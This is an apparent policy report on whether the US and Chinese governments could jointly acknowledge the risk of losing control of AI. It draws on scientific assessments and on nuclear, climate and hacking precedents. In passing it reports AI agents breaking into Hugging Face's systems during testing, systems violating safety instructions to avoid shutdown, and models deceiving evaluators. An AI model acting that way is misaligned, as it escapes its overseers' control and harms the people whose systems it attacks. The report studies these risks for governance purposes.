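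The change of host and of American policy explains the difference between these texts better than the subject of the meetings does. Bletchley was about safety, whereas the G20 and APEC exist mainly to discuss economics, but the G20 offers a partial test because its membership has hardly changed. In September 2023 its leaders listed "appropriate human oversight" among the matters that governments must address to develop AI responsibly, and the Bletchley governments adopted most of that list two months later. In September 2026, G20 ministers met specifically to discuss AI and innovation and left human oversight out, although they had three documents to fill and so had more room for the phrase than leaders covering the whole world economy.

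China's part in removing the wording is easier to overlook because it never led the removal. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration and the Carolina Principles without the wording, and accepted the same omission as host in Shenzhen. Xi made his White House appeal for human control only three weeks after China endorsed the Carolina Principles. Beijing may have judged that a non-binding text was not worth a dispute before a summit. It also shares one of the Principles' aims, since a clause on national sovereignty protects Chinese AI policy as much as American policy.

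### Does Bletchley still count?

Neither government is known to have withdrawn from the Bletchley Declaration, and the British government's copy, updated in February 2025, still lists both countries. The commitments were made in the name of countries, so they did not lapse when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order but has taken no comparable step against the Declaration, perhaps because it does not oblige him to do anything.

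The United States came closest to repudiating Bletchley at the Paris summit. In a speech there, Vance dismissively alluded to Bletchley, calling AI safety "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". The United States then refused to sign a statement that praised Bletchley. The statement also included passages on inclusion and sustainability that the Trump administration disliked for other reasons, so the refusal does not prove that Washington rejects the sentence on control. But nothing in the public accounts of the 2026 talks suggests that American officials have cited that sentence.

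Beijing's position is more settled than Washington's. China praised the Bletchley summit in the Paris statement, Xi has since called for measures to "forestall loss of control", and he is the only one of the American, British and Chinese leaders of November 2023 still in office. He could quote the Declaration to Trump without embarrassment, whereas Trump would have to explain why he calls the same fear a hoax. In practice, the Declaration has some influence on China and very little on the United States, although American officials had raised the subject most insistently.

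The Bletchley Declaration is now mainly useful as a source of wording. If the two governments wanted to write a joint sentence, they could start from "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which Chinese and American officials have both approved before. They would do better to borrow the phrase without naming the Declaration, since Trump is unlikely to reaffirm a text from Biden's time. Officials could also use the Declaration as an excuse to say nothing more. A Chinese official could tell American visitors that Beijing acknowledged the danger in 2023 and has nothing to add, and an American official could tell Congress the same about Washington. Both would be describing the text accurately, but they would be leaving out that in 2023 no AI agents had yet attacked a company on their own initiative, and that the American president has since changed.

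The Carolina Principles are the next multilateral text on AI due to reach Trump and Xi. G20 leaders are expected to adopt them formally in Miami in December. If they do so without amendments, both presidents will have endorsed a document on governing new technology that does not mention human control.

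## Whether scientific assessments could carry the acknowledgment

Trump would have to contradict himself to declare that people could lose control of AI. He might find it easier to sign a sentence that quotes scientists. On climate change, governments approve a scientific finding and their diplomats then cite it in political texts, so no leader has to vouch for the science personally. In a joint text on AI, the two presidents could "note the scientific finding that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking". They would first need a body whose findings both governments accept, and the finding would have to be plain enough to count as an acknowledgment.

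### How governments approve findings on climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research and does none of its own. Its member governments take part at fixed points.

1. Experts propose an outline for a report, and the governments agree on it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected bureau chooses the authors.
3. The authors write several drafts. Other experts comment on them, and later governments do too.
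4. The authors condense the report into a summary for policymakers. Government delegates go through it line by line with the authors in the room, and a sentence stays only if the delegations can all live with it.
5. The governments accept the full report as a whole, without discussing each line.

The IPCC has a separate word for each level of endorsement. Governments "approve" a summary line by line and "accept" the long chapters behind it (IPCC, 2018). By accepting the chapters, they agree that these give "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter" (IPCC, 2024). After that, the authors may make only minor edits and the changes needed to make the chapters consistent with the summary, so wording that delegates settle in the summary can alter the chapters.

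Approval commits a government to an account of the science but not to any policy, and governments have found ways to weaken even that commitment. In October 2018, during Trump's first term, governments adopted the summary of the IPCC's report on global warming of 1.5°C after a week of disputes, including one over how to describe gaps in knowledge. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman 2018) reports that the United States refused to endorse the findings. At the UN climate talks in Poland that December, the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in opposing a text that would "welcome" the report. They wanted only to "note" it, and the negotiators eventually agreed to welcome its "timely completion". American and Chinese drafters would probably have the same argument over whether to "welcome" or "note" an assessment.

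The IPCC's approval process still gives diplomats sentences they can quote to each other. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how sentences from the summaries end up in ministers' speeches and shape negotiations. When a Chinese official quotes an IPCC summary to an American, American delegates have already accepted the wording. Nobody can yet quote a scientific finding about AI that the other side's delegates have accepted in this way.

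### Who stands behind the assessments of AI

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 asked for a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The British government commissions it, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the work. Bengio explained in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the 2024 interim edition made no policy recommendations because the governments had asked for none. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

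Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel for the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The advisers gave "technical feedback only", according to the report's contributors' page, and the independent experts who wrote the text had full discretion over it. No government approves the text. A government that nominates an adviser helps to check the science, but it commits itself to much less than it would by accepting an IPCC report.

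China nominated advisers for both full editions of the International AI Safety Report. The United States backed the 2025 edition, which experts wrote mostly while Biden was president, but declined to back the 2026 edition, as the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed. The list of advising countries published by IISD, a Canadian research institute, includes China but not the United States. If the two presidents cited the 2026 edition, Trump would be relying on a report that his own administration had declined to back.

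The UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in August 2025. Its 40 members, two of them American and two Chinese, serve in a personal capacity. The panel's mandate is to report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, without telling governments what to do. It could therefore report findings about agents that escape a company's tests, but not about the weapons decisions that Bessent says the two presidents discussed in Shenzhen.

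Washington opposed the panel from the start. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. China's delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building, or help for countries with less AI expertise, as a "core issue". Beijing's support for the panel is therefore weak evidence of its view of runaway agents.

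Governments also have no power to approve what the panel writes. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run, but richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The Assembly then adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel should set its own rules, whereas all the IPCC's member governments meet to set its rules.

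Other groups of scientists have made joint statements without government involvement. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers, among them Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. An international group of researchers also agreed on a list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a chapter on control and a companion report on managing AI agents. Two of the companion's ten principles, least privilege and traceable identity, correspond closely to measures for agents that a Korean columnist found in version 3.0 of TC260's framework. Engineers advising the Chinese regulator and the researchers in Singapore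 seem to be arriving at the same remedies without any diplomatic text to guide them.

| Source | Part governments play | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC summaries | Approve every line | Approved the 2018 summary but did not endorse its findings | Takes part in approval |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Nominate advisers | Backed it | Nominated an adviser |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Nominate advisers | Declined to back it | Nominated an adviser |
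| UN scientific panel | Appoint the members | Voted against | Supported it |
| IDAIS statements | None | None | None |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore publishes it | None | None |

### What the scientists have concluded about control

Bengio presented the 2025 edition in Paris five days before Vance's speech there. Free Malaysia Today headlined its article *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), but the experts had reported disagreement about how likely that was. "Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", they wrote, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

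In the 2026 edition, the experts judged that existing systems could not yet cause such a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. They had in mind systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The attack on Hugging Face would not count by that standard, because OpenAI could stop it once it knew. The experts also finished writing five months before the attack.

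The UN panel took a different approach in its preliminary report, released on 1 July, before the attack. "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking," its members wrote. They added that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of agents violating them is accumulating. In laboratory tests, systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the report included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). However, no member had to endorse every point.

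The panel's sentence about methods suits a joint text better than a forecast would. It describes the current state of engineering, so scientists who think a catastrophic loss of control is implausible can still agree with it, and so can governments. It is close to the passage on predictability in Trump's AI Action Plan, and its most obvious implication is more research, which the plan already recommends.

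China's state news agency, Xinhua, relayed the wider warning in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In it, Bengio says science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". This is only weak evidence of Beijing's view, because Xinhua was reporting a UN press release, but it suggests that Chinese censors do not treat the idea as off limits.

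The panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack on 21 September, three days before Xi visited the White House. The brief defined loss of control broadly enough to cover part of what happened in July. Bengio listed three conditions for loss of control in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026): a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". A company was training and testing the agents at the time, but the systems they broke into were real.

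The brief also gives a reason not to treat runaway agents as a "reliability" problem. When a system pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, greater competence can make the problem worse, because the system gets better at reaching the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the passage at length.

The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat that uncertainty as reassuring. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This point is the most useful for the talks because it gives each government a selfish reason to want the other's incident reports. The brief has less authority than the July report because the panel issued it as an unedited advance version and, as Oweke points out, such briefs get less scientific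 scrutiny than the annual reports.

### What approval would do to a finding

Trump rejects global mechanisms for AI, and in January 2026 he ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC. His officials would probably object to a UN panel's sentence because of its source, even if they accepted its content, and the two Americans on the panel would not change that. Chinese officials prefer UN forums, so they would rather cite the UN panel than a report commissioned in London. Brookings (2026) described the same divide widening across the AI meetings of June and July, which included the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

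Bengio leads or helps to lead both assessments, so a sceptical official could more easily dismiss them together. But more than 100 experts contributed to one, and 40 scientists from 37 countries wrote the other.

Even if both governments accepted a source, they would probably weaken its findings if they reviewed them line by line. In March 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the summary that closed the IPCC's last cycle, in a session that ran 49 hours over time. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reported that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, succeeded in weakening the message. IISD, whose reporters were the only media allowed to watch, gave a milder account in which no single delegation dominated. Even on that account, the United States and China, which would both have to approve a finding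 on AI, have experience trimming scientists' wording.

Beijing and Washington would probably each want to cut something from the UN panel's July report. Beijing would not want to put its name to the statement that highly capable open-source models are difficult to control. Washington would object to the description of existing governance measures as fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and insufficient, since the White House Accord relies on companies to check themselves. The sentence about lacking reliable methods singles out neither country's industry, so it has a better chance of being kept.

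The two governments could avoid diluting a finding by citing it as published, without reviewing it. They could still choose the mildest sentence available, or "note" a strong one, which would admit that scientists had reached the finding without agreeing with it. An American official could defend such a text to Trump as a remark about scientists, while Chinese officials could call it an American acknowledgment. Because both readings would be defensible, the text would be worth less than a sentence in the governments' own words.

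Speed is another reason not to copy the IPCC, whose assessment cycles take six to seven years. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over six years at that rate, the length would double at least ten times, and ten doublings is roughly a thousandfold increase. The trend may not last, but an assessment made on the IPCC's timetable would describe obsolete systems. The UN panel wrote its brief within two months of the disclosure of the attack, and according to its *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will be ready in time for a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The panel can work at that pace partly because no government has to approve the text.

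### An assessment by two countries

A bilateral assessment would avoid the dispute over the UN. The US National Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Sciences could appoint a small group to answer one question, such as whether developers can reliably monitor and stop their most capable agents. No think tank or government is known to have proposed this. The closest suggestion, published in China-US Focus, is that a joint committee of experts and officials keep a list of warning signs.

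Arms control provides a modest precedent. In 2008 the American academy and a group of Chinese scientists published a joint glossary of nuclear security terms in English and Chinese, but Brookings and Tsinghua have so far published their work on AI terms separately. A group writing in both languages would also have to decide what 失控 ("loss of control") means before it could report a finding.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution, so Beijing would in effect have approved anything it signed, but the American academy is a private body, and a president can ignore its advice to the government. An assessment would commit Trump only if he had asked for it. He could request one without saying that the danger is real, and doing so would fit the exchange on testing methods that Bessent described in November. The scientists would also need access to test results from OpenAI, Anthropic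 and their Chinese rivals, and neither government has yet offered the other any.

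## Whether a shared sentence changes what governments do

A sentence that two presidents sign, with or without scientists' support, matters only if it changes what someone does. This is hard to show, since governments tend to agree on such sentences when they are already changing course for other reasons. The best evidence comes from a sentence that the United States and the Soviet Union adopted in 1985 and three that the United States and China accepted later, on climate change, commercial hacking and nuclear launches.

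### The nuclear sentence of 1985

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. In their joint statement, they agreed "that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985). They also promised to speed up arms talks already under way and not to seek military superiority.

Neither side had prepared a draft, partly because their aims were so far apart, according to the National Security Archive (2005), a research centre that publishes declassified documents. Gorbachev wanted Reagan to reaffirm SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and to accept a reading of an older treaty that would have ended the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. He got neither, but he did get the sentence, which he stressed repeatedly after he returned home.

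Talks at the next summit, in Reykjavik in October 1986, collapsed over missile defence. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a category of missiles, and START I cut long-range weapons in 1991. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the sentence with helping create the conditions for both treaties. The Nuclear Museum puts more weight on the rapport between Reagan and Gorbachev, which George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, noticed at the closing ceremony. On that account, the rapport produced the joint statement and also helped the later negotiations, so it is hard to tell how much the statement itself contributed.

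Reagan had expressed a similar view in 1982, so Geneva did not change his mind. The sentence more plausibly mattered in Moscow. Gorbachev had little else to show for the summit, and repeatedly telling his country that nobody can win a nuclear war would have made it harder for him to justify more missiles. There is good evidence that he used the sentence at home, but much less evidence that it changed a particular decision.

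Leaders have repeated the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in very different circumstances. Reagan and Gorbachev called it their "solemn conviction" in December 1987, in a statement the Los Angeles Times reprinted as *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement*, and signed the INF Treaty at the same summit. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in June 2021, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Russia invaded Ukraine eight months later, but the sentence addressed only nuclear war and did not forbid the invasion.

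New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the sentence nine months later and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association in the United States, welcomed the sentence but said, "We need much more than rhetoric."

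The wording was the same in 1987, when arms control was advancing, and in 2026, when its main treaty had just lapsed, so the wording alone does not explain the difference.

### The climate announcement of 2014

The climate announcement is the closest precedent in form, because two presidents jointly named a danger. In The White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), Barack Obama and Xi called climate change "one of the greatest threats facing humanity" and committed to working toward an agreement in Paris the following year. They also set targets. According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014), the United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030.

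Obama and Xi issued two more joint statements on climate in the next two years, and China-US Focus' *The Path to Paris* (2021) credits them with helping the Paris Agreement enter into force early. At a Brookings (2015) event just after the Paris conference, the speaker introducing Todd Stern, the chief American climate negotiator, said the 2014 deal had "transformed the global landscape", though people tend to be generous when introducing a guest.

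Both governments already had their own reasons to act on climate change. Asia Society's *How U.S.-China Cooperation Spurred Global Momentum on Climate Change* traces the cooperation to changes at home, including Obama's plan to cut emissions from power stations. Kelly Sims Gallagher, who was on the American negotiating team, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that each country set its own target. Earlier talks, in which countries bargained over one another's targets, had failed at Copenhagen in 2009. In a February 2014 joint statement published by China's Foreign Ministry, the two governments agreed to exchange their plans for the years after 2020 through a working group they had launched the year before.

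The announcement probably had its main effect on other countries. *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, a 2019 article in Perspectives on Politics, analyses the talks using the idea of a k-group, the smallest number of countries whose joint effort makes cooperation worthwhile for each of them. That group had to include both the United States and China, but other governments had learned to distrust American promises. Bill Clinton's administration helped to shape the 1997 Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Obama publicly announced a target beside Xi, which gave other governments some reason to think that both large emitters would take part this time.

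Eckersley found in *Rethinking leadership* that China was mostly a "defensive co-operator" until the last year of the negotiations, when it shared leadership with the United States at important moments. That year began at about the time of the announcement, so the announcement may have helped shift China's position, or a shift already under way may have led the two leaders to make it.

### The hacking pledge of 2015

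Obama and Xi agreed on 25 September 2015 that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for economic advantage. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 72 groups it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful network intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Reuters reported in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) that breaches by groups based in China had fallen by 90 per cent in two years and that Beijing seemed to be keeping its word.

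The dates don't fit that explanation well. FireEye found that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. If intrusions had fallen by the same percentage each month for 24 months, they would already have been down about 76 per cent by the time of the pledge, 15 months in, leaving only 14 points of the 90-point decline for the months after it. The pledge's share was probably smaller still, because the steepest drop came in the summer before it.

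FireEye offered other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under central control, and press and company reports had been exposing Chinese units since early 2013. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage, the first charges of that kind against foreign officials. By September 2015 newspapers were reporting that Washington was preparing sanctions, and a week before Xi's visit Obama warned of "significant strains" on the relationship. NDTV reported that Kevin Mandia, FireEye's new chief executive, credited the indictments and embarrassment over a 2013 report by his own firm, Mandiant.

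FireEye had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline in Chinese hacking. It later cut its revenue forecast for the year from $780–810 million to $716–728 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

A defender of the pledge could argue that the negotiations themselves caused the summer drop. FireEye similarly suggested that Beijing might have arranged the lull to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. If so, the prospect of a shared text changed conduct for a while, when the alternative was sanctions.

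Intrusions could be counted, but nobody could say how many broke the pledge, because it covered only theft for economic gain. After the pledge, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One had been collecting data on navigation software, which is useful to both manufacturers and air forces. Kimmel recalled that the agreement did not last.

### After Lima

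The Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate, and it has had the fewest visible results of the four. There is no public evidence that either government changed its nuclear command arrangements because of it. Little needed to change if MacCarthy and Schonander are right that both governments already meant to keep people in charge of a launch.

The Lima statement covers only nuclear decisions, and neither government has held back its use of AI in other parts of the armed forces. Liao, the Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. The US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd's Epoch Times article *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly introduced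 two bills in June to protect human judgment and accountability in the American armed forces, but Congress had passed neither by late November.

Trump has not repeated the sentence in writing. He had an obvious opportunity in Shenzhen, where he, Xi and Putin addressed nuclear war and nuclear risk in a single paragraph. The full text from Xinhua does not mention human control. Putin's presence may explain the omission, since Sullivan described earlier Russian opposition. But Trump and Xi also met without Putin that day and published no shared sentence on the subject.

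If Bessent's account of the two leaders' oral understanding is right, the idea behind Lima has survived a change of American president. But the leaders have not renewed the text, so an official who wanted to hold Beijing to its word would still have to quote the 2024 sentence.

### The sceptical case

A sceptic can explain all four cases without crediting the shared statements. Reagan believed that a nuclear war could not be won before he went to Geneva, and Chinese hacking was already falling before the pledge. Each country chose its own climate target, and neither planned to let a machine launch missiles. Governments sign statements about what they already intend to do, so few of those that sign needed persuading. On this view, the two governments will be able to agree on a sentence about loss of control once both fear it for their own reasons, and by then they will be acting anyway.

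A joint statement can also take the place of action. The Shenzhen declaration let three leaders look responsible about nuclear war in the year that New START lapsed. The 2015 pledge probably weakened Obama's case for the sanctions he had threatened. Trump could likewise sign a sentence on AI and treat the matter as settled. He told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reported. He would be under less pressure to slow down once he had a joint statement to point to.

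A statement that a government later disowns can do lasting damage too. *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* argues that the US retreat from the Kyoto Protocol harmed negotiations for more than a decade, because other delegations assumed the United States would not keep its promises.

The sceptic is probably right that a shared sentence seldom creates a shared interest, but the argument is weaker when the interest already exists. Most of the nearly 200 parties to the climate talks in 2014 had no part in the bargaining between Washington and Beijing, but they could see the result, and it gave them better grounds for making their own plans. Gorbachev's use of the nuclear sentence was also a real, though modest, effect, and in both cases the words reached people outside the negotiations.

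### What the words needed beside them

The table gives the most favourable reading of each case that the evidence allows.

| Sentence | Costly act beside it | Audience it reached | What outsiders could check | Likeliest effect of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, 1985 | None at the time; a treaty two years later | The Soviet public | Missiles, once there was a treaty | An argument Gorbachev could use at home |
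| Climate, 2014 | A national target from each side | American voters and other governments | Emissions | More confidence among other countries |
| Hacking, 2015 | American indictments and the threat of sanctions | American companies | Intrusions, but not their motives | Possibly a lull around the summit |
| Nuclear launches, 2024 | None | Mostly specialists | Nothing | A precedent for later talks |

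Arms negotiators and the climate working group were already at work when their leaders agreed on a sentence, so officials could follow up on it immediately. No comparable body existed to follow up on the Lima statement. The two governments had held talks on AI once, in Geneva six months earlier, and did not hold them again.

A domestic audience helped only where a leader or the press kept the words in public view. Inside Energy & Environment (2014), a blog on energy law, found that every major American outlet it surveyed ran the climate announcement among its lead stories, while Chinese media gave it a very different emphasis. The same text can therefore put more domestic pressure on one leader than on the other.

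An act that places a burden on a government looks like the most important of these conditions. In the climate case, each president accepted a target that his own country would find expensive. In the hacking case, the burden came from Washington's threats, and the decline began around the time of the first indictments. The Lima sentence placed no burden on either side, and nothing measurable followed. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the earlier game with invented payoffs, in which a statement helps only if it makes the other side's restraint more believable.

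### A sentence on loss of control

A sentence acknowledging that people could lose control of AI would not commit either government to anything, so neither could violate it. Anyone judging its effect would have to look at what the governments did afterward, and the two have not agreed on anything to measure.

Outsiders could see some of the evidence. An intrusion leaves traces in the victim's network, which is how Hugging Face could disclose the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A security company could count such attacks much as FireEye did, but not cases of models deceiving their evaluators inside a laboratory, which leave no trace outside it. Silence on the incident channel would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had happened or that nobody was reporting.

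The problem of motive would also be worse than it was in 2015, when investigators had to guess why a Chinese group had stolen a file. With AI agents, they would also have to establish whether anyone had ordered the intrusion. A government could blame a deliberate attack on a runaway system, and its rival could refuse to believe such a claim when it was true. A shared sentence naming loss of control makes that excuse easier to offer unless the two governments also agree on what evidence, such as an agent's logs, must accompany the claim.

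It would be more useful to watch what the two governments do alongside the sentence. Washington could require every frontier developer to report losses of control, as California already does when they cause injury or death. Beijing could make the human-control provisions of TC260's framework binding. Each government could announce its own measure in the same document without bargaining over the other's, as Obama and Xi did with their emissions targets. This would suit Trump's dislike of global rules. He told Fox News after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. But he ruled out any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and the companies would resist a reporting duty strict enough to reassure Beijing.

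The dialogue agreed in September is the obvious body to follow up on a shared sentence, but no session had been reported by 3 December. The climate working group, by contrast, had been running for more than a year when the presidents made their announcement. If the AI dialogue does not start meeting, officials will have no forum for acting on the sentence.

The climate precedent is a weaker guide to AI in one respect, because its main benefit was that other countries followed, and few other countries build frontier models. The followers who matter most for AI are the American and Chinese companies, which already know about the danger and are mainly waiting to see whether their rivals will have to slow down too.
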